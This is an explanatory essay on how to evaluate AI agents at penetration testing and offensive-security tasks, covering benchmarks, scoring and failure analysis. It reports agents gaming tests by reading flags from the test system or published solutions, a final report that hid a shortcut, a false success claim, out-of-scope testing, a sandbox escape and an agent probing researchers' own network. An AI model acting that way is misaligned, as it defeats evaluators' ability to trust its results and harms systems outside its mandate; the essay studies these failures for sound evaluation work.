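Weissman lists five possible stopping points for a penetration test. The team may have found an agreed number of flaws, used up an agreed amount of time, reached a dummy target, broken the security policy badly enough, or run out of money and people. He writes that teams most often stop because they run out of money and people.

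### What a client needs besides flaws

A client and a tester must first agree on the kind of work. Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues, in *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security*, distinguish three services. A vulnerability assessment lists as many potential weaknesses as possible. A penetration test examines particular weaknesses in depth to confirm that they are real and show what harm they could do. Red teaming simulates a whole attack campaign to see whether the organisation notices and responds.

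The agreement also sets the scope. Some clients forbid certain tools or allow testing only at certain times. NIST tells testers who receive a list of network addresses to verify before testing begins that the public ones belong to the client. Contracts limit the length of the test as well, and Missotten and colleagues point out that tests rarely reproduce the long period real intruders spend moving through a network.

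Testers must take care not to harm the systems they are examining, whereas an exam candidate who breaks a machine can reset it. NIST warns that even experienced testers cannot entirely remove the risk of harm. Weissman recommends working on a separate copy, which protects the real users, but NIST notes that copies usually differ from the live system in ways that can hide vulnerabilities. On a live system, testers may have to stop just before the step that would prove their finding, because it would do damage.

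The client also needs to know which findings matter. NIST expects testers who get into a system to work out what information an intruder could then read, change or remove. The Michigan students found ways to get free computer time and ways to take over the whole machine, and simply counting flaws would treat these as equal. Rating each flaw separately can also mislead. Weissman describes an attack in which testers gained control of an operating system by combining three flaws that were each harmless alone.

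The final report describes the weaknesses, rates the risk and explains how to reduce it. It has to stay confidential until the client has fixed the weaknesses. At Michigan, news of one flaw leaked during the project, and the students became more careful.

According to course slides from UC Davis, a penetration study is useful for its documentation and conclusions, not for whether the break-in succeeded. A team that fails to get in can still report which parts of the system it examined and which attacks those parts withstood, but it cannot conclude that the system has no flaws. Weissman writes that a test is only as thorough as the testers' knowledge, skill and diligence, so a client who receives a report with no findings needs to know who tested the system, which parts they examined and how long they spent.

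## Deciding what to investigate, and scoring findings without an answer key

Exam-style tasks have a fixed target that is known to be vulnerable, so they barely test whether an agent can choose between several systems or recognise that one of them is secure.

Exam-style tasks also usually don't penalize wrong conclusions. An agent that mistakes a harmless oddity for a flaw gets no flag, so it knows to keep trying. A professional who makes the same mistake may put a false finding in the report, and the client's staff then waste time on it.

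Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes what seemed, in late 2025, a large gap between solving self-contained tasks and deciding what to investigate. On Cybench, a public set of CTF tasks, the best score had risen from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. On the hardest of Irregular's own self-contained tasks, success had gone from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60%. Irregular still judged that models could not keep up the cycle of observing, forming a hypothesis and testing it in a large, noisy environment. The models wrote correct commands but struggled to work out which condition to test next, or what to try when one path was blocked. Irregular warned against treating these limits as permanent.

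### The same flaws with and without a named target

*Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by Irregular and the security company Wiz, reports an experiment that varied how much the agents had to decide for themselves. The two companies built ten websites, each with a flaw modelled on a real incident, such as an exposed database or a way round the login. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. An experienced penetration tester had already solved all ten tasks, which confirmed that they were fair.

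In the first part, an agent received one website at a time and had to exploit its flaw to recover a flag. All three models solved the same nine tasks. On three of the nine, they succeeded in only 30% to 60% of runs, but the companies counted these as solved because an attacker could cheaply try again. Counting failed runs, a success cost less than $1 on six of the sites and $1 to $10 on the other three.

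To solve the tenth task, the agents had to find login details that the website's owner had left in public code repositories, but they kept attacking the site directly and never searched there. In another task, the flaw was a folder left open to the internet. Some runs missed it because the agents tried only a short list of likely folder names before moving on to much more sophisticated approaches. An experienced human tester would find such a folder quickly in a first survey of the site.

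In the second part, the companies gave the agents the domain that hosted all the websites and asked them to find vulnerabilities anywhere on it. The flaws were the same, but the agents no longer solved all nine tasks. They often found several flags in a run, but each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much as before. They jumped between sites, tested superficial problems and seldom pursued a promising lead in depth, whereas the human tester narrowed the search once something looked interesting.

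Because the flaws stayed the same, the drop in performance is fairly direct evidence that choosing where to look was difficult for these models. The companies do not give the number of tasks solved in the second part, so it is hard to say how difficult. The agents still had flags to confirm when they had succeeded. According to SC Media's *AI agents solve 9 of 10 web security CTF challenges*, they were told to find all ten flags, which would mean they also knew how many there were. The experiment therefore tested where agents look, but not whether they can tell a real flaw from a false one. Wiz Research and Irregular observed that without a clear sign of success, agents report more false positives and exaggerate the severity of minor findings.

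Flags can mislead evaluators too. One agent ran out of ideas for attacking its target website and began to explore the surrounding test environment. A set-up mistake let it reach a database that contained the flag, and it submitted the flag without finding the flaw in the website. The companies then fixed the environment.

They also describe a real investigation, in which Wiz's software had flagged suspicious activity on a customer's server. An agent received three web addresses from a quick initial search and spent about an hour and 500 tool calls on them without success. A human investigator then searched a much longer list of possible addresses and found an exposed management page in about five minutes. The comparison favours the human, who had watched the agent fail and was not limited to the three addresses. But the agent never questioned whether those addresses were the right place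 to look, a habit that would rarely hurt it in an exam-style task.

### Adding safe machines and more targets

Some newer benchmarks keep the flags but give the agent several possible targets. In *PACEbench*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) criticise CTF tasks for a "presumption of guilt", meaning the agent can assume its target is vulnerable. Their benchmark has 17 tasks with a single vulnerable host (a machine or service on a network) and seven "blended" tasks with several hosts, where the agent does not know how many are vulnerable. Some of the hosts in the blended tasks are distractors, which are fully updated copies of ordinary applications with no known flaw.

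The best of seven models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 41% on single-host tasks and 26% on blended tasks, with five attempts at each task. GPT-5-mini fell from 35% to 26% and o4-mini from 29% to 16%. Two weaker models that had solved a few single-host tasks scored zero on the blended ones.

Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the distractors, but their task list gives this explanation little support. Only two of the seven blended tasks contain any safe hosts, and those two account for four of the 19 flaws. The paper's main example is a flaw that several models exploited on its own but none exploited in a blended task. The paper describes that task as including safe hosts, but the task list shows none. The agents also had fewer steps per flaw in blended tasks, with up to 80 steps for a single host and 150 for a whole blended task, which usually contained three flaws. The results suggest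 that agents of that generation did worse when they had to divide a limited number of steps between several targets, but they are weak evidence about whether agents waste time on safe machines.

*CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) goes further by placing 40 vulnerable web services on one machine. The services come from public CTF competitions and other challenge collections. The agent has to discover them, decide which are worth pursuing and recover as many flags as it can. Gemini 3 Pro did best of six models, with 11 correct flags out of 13 submitted. DeepSeek V4 Pro submitted only eight flags, but all were correct. The other four models found five to seven correct flags each.

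These scores are low, but it is unclear how much of the difficulty came from choosing which services to investigate. The main results do not include a test of the same models on the same services one at a time, so the challenges may simply have been hard. The scaffold also made many of the choices. It scanned the machine for services, queued them all and sent a separate team of agents to each, with a rule for abandoning a service after a set number of attempts without a significant finding. For the models, the test was therefore closer to 40 separate tasks than the design suggests. Every service was vulnerable, so no model had to conclude that one was secure.

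### Agents and professionals on a university network

A real network has no planted flags, so evaluators must judge each reported weakness on its merits. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes such an evaluation on a large research university's live computer science network of about 8,000 hosts. The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each to take part and asked them to work for at least ten hours.

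The researchers also ran six existing agents and two versions of ARTEMIS, a scaffold they had built. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model sends out sub-agents to follow leads, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. One version used GPT-5 throughout, and the other used several models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each version ran for 16 hours, but only the first 10 counted.

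The researchers worked with the university's IT staff to assess the reports and fix the weaknesses. Each valid finding earned between 1 and 8 points for severity, plus points for how hard it was to detect and exploit. The table shows the top three entrants and the other agents that found anything.

| Place out of 15 | Entrant | Reports | Share valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
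| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

Three more agents found nothing, two because they refused the task and one because it stalled early. ARTEMIS's second place does not depend much on the scoring formula, since it would also have come second on severity alone and third on the number of valid findings.

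The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional at $60. The paper's summary mentions the second place alongside a cost of $18 an hour, but that was the cost of a different version, which came seventh. Neither version's cost includes the time of the researchers who watched the agents throughout.

Of the professionals' 71 reports, 69 were valid, compared with 15 of the 22 from the two versions of ARTEMIS. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password when the server had sent it back to the login page, which someone looking at the screen would have noticed immediately.

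ARTEMIS also struggled with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found they could take control of a Windows machine through a remote-control page in the browser. ARTEMIS examined the same system, reported some minor configuration faults and moved on. But working from the command line sometimes helped. Modern browsers would not open the management page of one old server, so the professionals gave up on it, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in.

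The researchers then tested whether ARTEMIS could have found four of the weaknesses it had missed. They gave the GPT-5 version hints at five levels of detail, the vaguest of which named only the host. It found each weakness at least once, succeeding in seven of the 12 trials with the more detailed hints and one of the eight with the two vaguest kinds. Lin and colleagues conclude that ARTEMIS had more trouble recognising a possible weakness than exploiting it. With vague hints, it often submitted a lesser flaw on the same host and never reached the important one. Even the vaguest hint identified the vulnerable machine, as exam-style tasks usually do.

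The study also shows that agents with similar CTF scores can perform very differently on a real network. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of the Cybench tasks and the simpler CyAgent scaffold solved 45.9%, a difference the researchers attributed to chance. On the university network, the same model scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent, partly because CyAgent stopped after less than two hours. Each agent had only one run on the network, so the exact size of the gap may be unreliable.

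These results describe models from 2025 and are a poor guide to how the best current agents would rank. The test also differed from an ordinary penetration test, which Lin and colleagues say usually lasts one to two weeks. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked.

### A productive agent that stayed on one lead

A more recent experiment shows why counting valid findings is not enough. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people eight hours to test a purpose-built network. Only its outer zone was reachable from outside, so participants had to find a way through it before they could test the internal systems. The researchers paired participants with similar experience and let one person in each pair use a coding agent running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They also ran the same agent alone for eight hours.

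Working alone, the agent made 22 valid findings, while people who had its help averaged 15.3 and those who did not averaged 5.6. But the agent never reached an internal system. It kept exploring one application in the outer zone, where it continued to make findings but found no way in. Thirteen of the 20 people with AI help found weaknesses in internal systems, as did three of the 20 without it.

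One assisted participant started on the same application as the lone agent. When progress stalled, the participant sent their own agent to a different application, which led into the internal network. Another participant accepted their agent's opinion that no viable leads remained, and stopped. The lone agent had only one run with one model, so a different model or a second run might have gone better. Still, a client who saw only the number of findings would have thought the lone agent more successful than most of the people, although it never tested the internal network.

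People without AI also found things that the assisted group missed, including ten high-severity findings and one critical one. Someone working without AI got the highest individual score. Of the 13 assisted participants who got inside, 12 used the same entry point. Two people without AI used another route, which none of the assisted participants managed to exploit. Agents running the same model may tend to choose the same leads. If so, adding more agents would widen the search less than adding people with different habits.

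Testers also have to decide what to leave alone. Yu and colleagues found that 15 of the 20 assisted participants tested systems outside the agreed scope, compared with two of the 20 unassisted participants. The lone agent did so 73 times. A typical CTF task cannot reveal this problem because it contains no systems that are off limits.

### Precision and recall

When a test can have many valid findings, evaluators need to know how many of an agent's reports are true and how many of the existing flaws it found. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure both. Most of them work for Ethiack, a security company, but the method does not depend on any particular product.

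Experts first list the target's known flaws, called the ground truth. A language model then compares each of the agent's reports with the list and notes every entry it might describe. Because several reports may fit the same entry, an algorithm then matches reports to entries one to one, making as many pairs as possible, so an agent that reports the same flaw five times gets credit for it once.

The pairs are true positives (TP). Reports that fit nothing on the list are false positives (FP), and flaws on the list that the agent did not report are false negatives (FN). Two measures follow from these counts:

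- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of reports that are true.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of known flaws that the agent found.

Suppose an agent submits 20 reports about a system with 30 known flaws. Twelve of the reports each describe a different known flaw, and the other eight match none of them. Precision is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and recall is 12 out of 30, or 40%.

F1 combines the two into a single figure, twice their product divided by their sum, which is 48% here. Conde and colleagues also use F0.5, which gives precision more weight and comes to about 55% in this example. It suits an organisation for which false reports are a particular problem.

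Duplicate reports can change the precision figure. If three of the eight unsuccessful reports had repeated flaws that the agent had already reported, the protocol would count them separately and not as false positives. Precision would then be 12 out of 17, or 71%. Lin and colleagues instead counted duplicates as invalid. The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS had six valid reports, four false ones and one duplicate, so its valid share was 55%. Excluding the duplicate would have raised it to 60%. Precision figures from different studies are comparable only if the studies treat duplicates the same way.

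Low precision creates work for whoever checks the reports. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, experts examined 411 candidate findings from people with AI assistance and 139 from people without it. They rejected 25.5% of the first group's candidates and, judging from the published averages, about 19% of the second's. The rates are fairly close, but the experts had to identify about 105 bad findings in the first group and about 27 in the second. They rejected some for lack of evidence and others for merely repeating or extending an earlier finding.

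Conde and colleagues tried their protocol on three deliberately vulnerable applications with 108 known flaws in total. They ran each of nine combinations of scaffold and model three times, and no single run found all the flaws. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best F1 score, with 81% precision. Strix, a scaffold built for penetration testing, reached about 95% precision with the same model but found fewer flaws. The better choice depends on whether a false report or a missed flaw would harm the client more.

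One of the three applications was originally a CTF task, and experts listed 20 vulnerabilities in it. Under the original scoring, an agent would get full marks for finding one of them and capturing the flag, but none for finding several others without reaching the flag.

The protocol requires several runs because the same agent can find different flaws each time. Evaluators report the average and the spread, and also score the combined findings as if they came from one long test. Over three runs, Strix with Claude Sonnet nearly doubled its recall and remained fairly precise. PentAGI, another scaffold, also found more flaws with the same model, but its accumulated false reports markedly lowered its precision.

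The language model that does the matching can also make mistakes. The researchers checked it against 50 reports that experts had already judged, and the model they chose got about one wrong on average. This is encouraging, but 50 is a small sample, and vaguely worded reports may be harder to match.

### Flaws that are not on the list

Recall is only as reliable as the list of known flaws. The builders of a CTF benchmark can count its flags, so Gemini 3 Pro's 11 correct flags out of 40 in CTFExplorer give a recall of 27.5%. Conde and colleagues point out that it is often impossible to know all the flaws in a realistic system in advance. A report that matches nothing on the list may be false, or it may describe a real flaw that the experts missed.

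They therefore recommend that experts regularly review unmatched reports and add any real flaws to the list. Evaluators can then rescore all the agents automatically. In the earlier example, suppose the experts find that four of the eight unmatched reports describe real flaws. The agent now has 16 valid reports, and the list has grown to 34 flaws. Suppose also that the system really has 60 flaws, although nobody knows this.

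| Basis for the score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original list of 30 flaws | 12/20 = 60% | 12/30 = 40% |
| List after expert review | 16/20 = 80% | 16/34 = 47% |
| All 60 flaws, if anyone knew them | 16/20 = 80% | 16/60 = 27% |

Evaluators can measure precision by checking every report, which is laborious, but this does not measure recall because some flaws may not appear in any report. The updated list of known flaws also favours agents whose findings helped build it. A new agent that finds unfamiliar flaws will look imprecise until an expert has reviewed its reports.

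On the university network, the ten professionals found 49 different valid weaknesses. Most were each found by only one or two people, which suggests that an eleventh professional would have found more. ARTEMIS found one that all ten had missed. Nobody knows what share of the network's weaknesses the people or the agents found.

The overlap between what two groups of testers find can give a rough idea of how much both have missed. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

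In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the people with AI assistance made 104 different findings and those without it made 62. The groups had 46 findings in common, so they made 120 between them. The unaided group made 44% of the assisted group's findings (46 of 104). If it also made 44% of all possible findings, there would be about 140 in total (62 divided by 0.44), and the two groups would have missed about 20. The agent working alone made eight findings that both groups had missed.

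This estimate assumes the groups searched independently and all findings were equally easy to make. In practice, both groups are likely to notice the obvious flaws, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. The assisted group's recall was 87% when measured against the 120 findings the two groups made together and 74% against the estimated 140, and the true figure may well be lower still.

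## Getting a correct idea to work: troubleshooting and long chains of steps

An agent that has chosen the right target and suspects the right flaw still has to make the attack work. If the attack fails, pass-or-fail scoring gives the agent a zero whether it never thought of the flaw, thought of it but made a mistake, or did everything correctly in a broken test environment.

These failures have different implications for risk. An agent that made a small mistake may succeed on its next attempt, or once someone improves its scaffold. An agent that never suspected the flaw may need a better model or a hint. If the environment was broken, the failure is not evidence about the agent. Evaluators have to read the run log to tell these cases apart. The log records the agent's commands, the output it received and, for some models, its reasoning.

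### An audit of successes and failures

Koyalwar, a researcher at the security company ProjectDiscovery, read logs of this kind and presented his findings at the BSides Las Vegas conference in 2026. *Watching Agents Work* describes his tests of four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and a group of Anthropic's models up to Claude Opus 4.8. The targets came from Argus, a set of 60 deliberately vulnerable web applications that the company Pensar introduced in *introducing apex*. Six didn't work, which left 54. The prompt told the model to hack the website and gave no hints or source code.

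Koyalwar also examined 54 failed runs (there were also 54 targets, apparently by coincidence). In 46 of them, the model had attacked the right flaw but could not complete the attack. Only one was a clear failure to find the flaw. One model worked out the whole attack, then failed because it left one character unencoded in a web form. Another read the correct server name in a file but sent 24 requests in a row to the wrong server.

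A model that knows what to do may still fail, either because it lacks the skill to do it or because it has the skill but did not use it in that run. Koyalwar could not separate these two causes. His two methods of measuring the split gave results that differed by a factor of about five.

He classified the failures himself and does not explain how he selected them, so the exact proportions may not be reliable. The vulnerabilities were also fairly easy to find, because each target was a self-contained application built to be vulnerable.

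The successes needed checking too. Half of them did not follow the path the builders had intended. Some models had found a different, genuine way to exploit the application, but others had benefited from faults in the test. In six challenges, the flag could be obtained without any attack, and in one of these an ordinary purchase revealed it. In one run, the model's attack was working by its sixth turn, but five turns later it found an exposed credential and used that to get the flag. Its final report described a clean success and did not mention the credential.

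Together, the open models solved 52 of the 54 targets and Anthropic's models solved 48. Koyalwar does not conclude that the open models were better, because changes to his test software altered the results by more than this four-target gap. The best single open model, Kimi K3, solved 45. The comparison leaves out Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, because their safeguards blocked the work.

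### Why small errors matter more in long attacks

Suppose each step of an attack independently has a 95% chance of working, and one failed step ends the attempt. An agent would complete a five-step attack 77% of the time but a 30-step attack only 21% of the time. If the agent could diagnose and repair half of its failures, each step would succeed 97.5% of the time. Its success rate would rise to 88% on the short attack and more than double, to 47%, on the long one. These numbers are invented, but they show why a short puzzle is a poor test of troubleshooting.

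In real attacks, later steps often depend on what the agent found earlier, so it needs to remember and reuse that information. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, reports on a systematic review by researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, that covered 111 studies. The researchers found that agents can handle separate stages of a penetration test but often lose track of information between them, including credentials such as passwords, sessions (connections that are already logged in) and routes from one machine to another.

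An agent might find a password on one machine and later try it on a system where it was never valid, or keep sending commands through a closed connection. According to the reviewers, when agents fail to spread through a network, it is usually because they are relying on outdated information about it. Agents also accept output that merely looks plausible as proof that an action worked, so a mistake at one stage can go unnoticed until much later.

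The reviewers recommend recording where each credential came from, who owns it, where the agent may use it and when it expires. They also advise against letting the same model both carry out an action and judge whether it succeeded.

On PentestEval, one benchmark in the review, the success rate over the whole process was 31%. But Incalmo, a research system, reached its targets in 37 of 40 simulated networks, while the strongest alternative did so in three. If the systems used comparable models, much of the difficulty came from the scaffold.

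Markovic does not say which models the studies tested. The reviewers drew on experiments from 2025 and 2026, and research takes months to publish, so most of the models were probably older than GPT-6 Astra. That model came out in September 2026 and has broken into AISI's Zero Energy range. The review is therefore more useful for deciding which failures evaluators should look for than for estimating how often the best current agents make them.

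### Making later decisions depend on earlier ones

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* tests whether a model can connect the stages of an attack. The company studies real incidents and turns the attackers' decisions into attack trees, which set out the possible ways to reach a goal and the conditions each step requires. It then builds new, private environments around these trees.

Suppose the goal is a hospital's payroll file. One route might require a finance employee's password, and another might require control of the backup server. An agent that has taken over a receptionist's account has neither, and must work out which one the account makes easier to get. If it tries the receptionist's password on every machine, monitoring software may block a route the agent would have needed later.

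The benchmark's three levels test a single skill, one branch of a tree, and a whole campaign with several possible routes. If a model has all the separate skills that a branch requires but fails on the branch, it probably has trouble combining them. Irregular also records how models fail, for example by losing track of the context, choosing the wrong branch, making plans that lead to a dead end, or troubleshooting badly. It concedes that its measurements of how errors build up over a long task are still coarse.

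Scores on the scenarios have risen quickly. In *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, an undated article about what appears to be the same suite, Irregular wrote that no model it had tested had solved any of it. Its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of 11 scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on a later set of 10, GPT-6 Astra solved 9 at least once and succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

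Models mastered Irregular's single-objective tasks, or "atomic challenges", earlier. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5, which was slightly weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol, had already solved all of them. This suggests that combining steps takes more than being able to do each one, although the scenarios may also contain harder steps. The success rates do not show which kinds of failure have become rarer.

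### Testing the stages separately

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Fudan University that tests two stages of an attack separately. Its web track has 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real applications, and its internal track has eight simulated company networks containing 156 hosts. An agent that is poor at breaking into large web applications can still show how well it spreads through a network. The separation is incomplete because agents on the internal track must first take over an entry machine.

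Each track also has three levels of hints. On the web track, the agent gets only the application's address at the first level, a list of vulnerable pages as well at the second, and the type of each flaw at the third. On the internal track, the hints provide a map of the network, then details of specific weaknesses.

GPT-5.5 running in Codex was the best of the six systems. Without hints, it found an average of 16.1% of the web vulnerabilities per attempt and completed 31.7% of the internal tasks. With more concrete hints, it reached 33.0% and 46.3%. Telling agents which pages were vulnerable substantially improved most of their web scores, while also telling them the type of flaw helped less consistently. On the internal track, the map didn't help several agents much, but details of specific weaknesses helped more.

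Finding the right page was therefore a large part of the difficulty on the web track, but not all of it. Even with hints, GPT-5.5 missed two thirds of the vulnerabilities. Some of these misses may be due to the step limit, since an agent had 150 steps for each application and the applications averaged about seven vulnerabilities.

Liu and colleagues conclude that web attacks failed mainly because agents explored too little, which is almost the opposite of Koyalwar's finding. GPT-5.5 detected 35% of the vulnerabilities two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away. Much of the disagreement is probably due to the different targets. A large real application has many pages where a flaw could be, whereas a small purpose-built one has fewer places to search. Findings about where agents fail may therefore not apply to a different kind of target.

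On the internal track, some agents failed because they did not use the access they had gained. In one network, the intended route began with a company wiki. Login details stored there gave access to a code repository, and the code revealed a flaw in another application. Agents took over the wiki but did not search it systematically, so they never reached the repository.

Deng and colleagues (2026) write in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* that agents have to maintain a coherent strategy over many steps and decide when to switch paths. Their specialised agent, PentestGPT-V2, also failed when Liu and colleagues tried it on the wiki task.

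Another case shows how much can depend on troubleshooting. GPT-5.5 attacked a vulnerable service with a ready-made Metasploit exploit and failed. In a separate attempt, it wrote its own exploit for the same service and took over the host. It picked the right target both times, but an evaluator who saw only the first result might have concluded that it couldn't exploit the service.

### Giving credit for partial progress

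Evaluators can also see where an agent fails by awarding points for milestones, such as finding a password or gaining an ordinary user's access. In *AutoPenBench*, Gioacchini, Delsanto and colleagues did this for an earlier set of 33 tasks.

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to ten CTF challenges in a benchmark called DeepRed. The milestones come from solutions that people had published online. One language model summarises the log of each run, and another decides which milestones the agent reached. Only outcomes count, so an agent can use any tool.

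The researchers compared these decisions with those of human raters using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The best combination of models averaged 0.72 with the humans, close to the average of 0.78 between pairs of humans. But a poor summary can leave out evidence the judge needs, and when Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, agreement was worse than chance whichever model did the judging.

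The best of ten models, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, reached 35% of the milestones on average, and the weakest reached 5%. In preliminary tests, no agent had captured the final flag in any of the ten challenges, so a pass-or-fail score would have given every agent zero. These were older and relatively cheap models, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best current agents can do.

In the logs, agents made most of their progress in the first 20 of up to 60 steps. After that, some repeated commands that had already failed, and others started over. Some got into an ordinary user's account and looked for the flag there, without trying to gain full control of the machine.

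An agent that reaches 35% of the milestones may complete the easy early steps every time and never break in, so its score is not its chance of success. BB Arena, a benchmark of 100 web targets, divides each target into four steps and counts it as solved only if the agent proves all four. On 25 November 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, with 22 targets solved. The number of solved targets is a better measure of complete attacks, but the results for each step are more useful for finding where an agent got stuck.

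### When an agent takes a different path

A common objection to milestones is that agents lose points for taking a valid path the evaluators didn't expect. Suppose a test has four milestones, and the last is full control of a server. One agent reaches the first three and gets stuck, so it scores 75%. Another takes over the server by an unexpected route that skips the second and third milestones, so it scores 50% even though it is the only one that succeeded.

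The problem is probably common, since half the successes in Koyalwar's audit departed from the intended path. AgentCyberRange has a similar weakness. Its software credits a web flaw only if the page matches one on the benchmark's list, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge may undercount valid attacks. For example, GPT-5.5 found an unlisted zero-day in ComfyUI, a popular program for AI-generated media. The researchers had to confirm it by hand and excluded such findings from the main score.

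Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest writing a separate series of milestones for each valid path. This works only for paths someone thought of in advance. For other paths, a reviewer can read the log of the whole run and decide whether the agent's route was legitimate.

Reading the logs also reveals passes that do not deserve credit. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit of 1,518 runs in which 22 models attempted 23 tasks under three prompts. Under the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution or reading the flag from the testing system. Excluding those passes lowered the pass rate to 26.1%. A strict warning greatly reduced cheating, but eight models still got passes by cheating.

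Reviewing logs is slow and can leave a model's behaviour unexplained. DeepRed's human raters needed several hours per run at first, and just under an hour with practice. Koyalwar found it much harder to explain the behaviour of closed models, because their developers release only summaries of the reasoning. A reviewer can see that such a model sent a faulty request, but may not be able to tell what the request was for.

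Evaluators can reduce the work by judging success on the final outcome and using milestones mainly to describe failures. They can then focus on reading successful runs that skipped an expected milestone, since in these the agent either found a valid alternative or took a shortcut through the test. They still need to sample the other runs, because an agent can pass every milestone and then use a shortcut to get the flag, as one model in Koyalwar's audit did.

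### Which faults to leave in a test

Professional testers have to deal with unreliable connections, outdated passwords and tools that do not work as expected. If evaluators remove every such problem, they also remove most of the need for troubleshooting.

AgentCyberRange includes some obstacles on purpose. Of its 156 internal hosts, 113 are decoys that play no part in the intended attack. Some machines restart periodically, so the agent must keep a way to get back in. Some networks run antivirus software, and in a few, another AI agent defends the network and reacts to repeated failed logins or conspicuous scanning.

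A deliberate fault and an accidental one can look the same to an agent. A lost connection might be due to a planned restart or a crash in the test software. Evaluators can tell the difference if they list the deliberate faults beforehand, have a person complete the task with all of them in place, and monitor the environment independently of the agent. AgentCyberRange's software checks that targets are ready and records why a run ended, such as a timeout, a login failure or an exhausted budget.

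When an agent fails for no clear reason, evaluators can repeat its last steps in a fresh copy of the environment. If a correct step fails there too, and no deliberately planted fault explains it, the test is probably defective. Evaluators can also remove one planted fault and run the task again. If the success rate rises from 30% to 60%, for instance, that fault accounts for much of the difficulty.

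Evaluators may reasonably exclude runs spoiled by a defect, but they should report how many they excluded and why. Liu and colleagues excluded 12 runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue for safety reasons. Excluding refusals makes sense when measuring ability, but the resulting score would overstate how often the same system completes the task in ordinary use.

The most useful faults to keep in a test are those that professionals encounter and that an agent can diagnose with its tools. If only the test's operators can repair a fault, the agent may start looking for a way around the test itself. In Koyalwar's audit, models interfered with the testing system most often when a challenge was impossible. They appeared to treat the testing system as part of the target, and he had not told them it was off limits.

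An accidental fault can also put other systems at risk. During one DeepRed run, the target machine shut down but the agent kept going. It scanned the researchers' local network and began probing other computers before they noticed and stopped it.

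## Tests in which no solution was planted

An agent's success in breaking into a system is evidence of different abilities depending on whether it recognised a published flaw from its training, found a new flaw that the testers planted, or discovered a weakness that nobody knew about.

| | Published flaw | New flaw planted by the testers | Nothing placed or located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | ExploitBench | The Last Ones | FrontierCyber, Zero Energy |
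| Could the model have seen the answer in training? | Yes | Not the exact answer, but probably similar ones | Unlikely, unless someone published it without the testers noticing |
| Do the testers know there is a way in? | Yes | Yes | No |

Tasks built on published or planted flaws are exam-style. When nobody has placed or located a flaw, the testers don't know whether there is a way in unless an agent succeeds.

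Some tests fall between these categories. Irregular once asked GPT-5.6 Sol to run code outside a sandbox, a restricted environment that isolates a program from the rest of the computer. The sandbox's developers had added a fix for a flaw to their public source code 55 minutes before the test began, but users didn't get the fixed version until four days later. The model noticed the fix, worked out that the installed version still had the flaw, and completed its attack about five hours after the fix appeared. The flaw was too new to be in the training data, but it was no longer unknown. A model without access to the public code would have had to find it unaided.

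### ExploitBench and training-data leakage

After a maintainer fixes a software flaw, security researchers often publish explanations of it and sometimes working attacks. A model trained on this material may recall the answer when tested on the same flaw, instead of working it out. Evaluators call this training-data leakage, or contamination.

OpenAI had this concern about GPT-6 Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, so it built a second version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. All were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. OpenAI reported that Astra did much better on these flaws than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far fewer tokens, but the text of its announcement gives no percentage. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a secondary source, puts Astra's score at 39%.

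noze takes the distance between 100% and 39% as a measure of how little the perfect score meant. Leakage probably explains part of the gap, but there are other possible explanations. OpenAI chose only high-severity flaws for the new version, and these may be harder to exploit than the original ones. The scoring may also differ, since OpenAI describes the new result as a rate of "arbitrary code-execution", which means that the attacker can run any code they like. And 20 flaws is a small sample in which each flaw is worth five percentage points.

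An evaluator could test the leakage explanation by giving both versions to an older model trained before any of the flaws became public. If its score fell just as sharply on the newer flaws, that would mean they are simply harder. The comparison would work only if the older model could solve a fair number of the original tasks.

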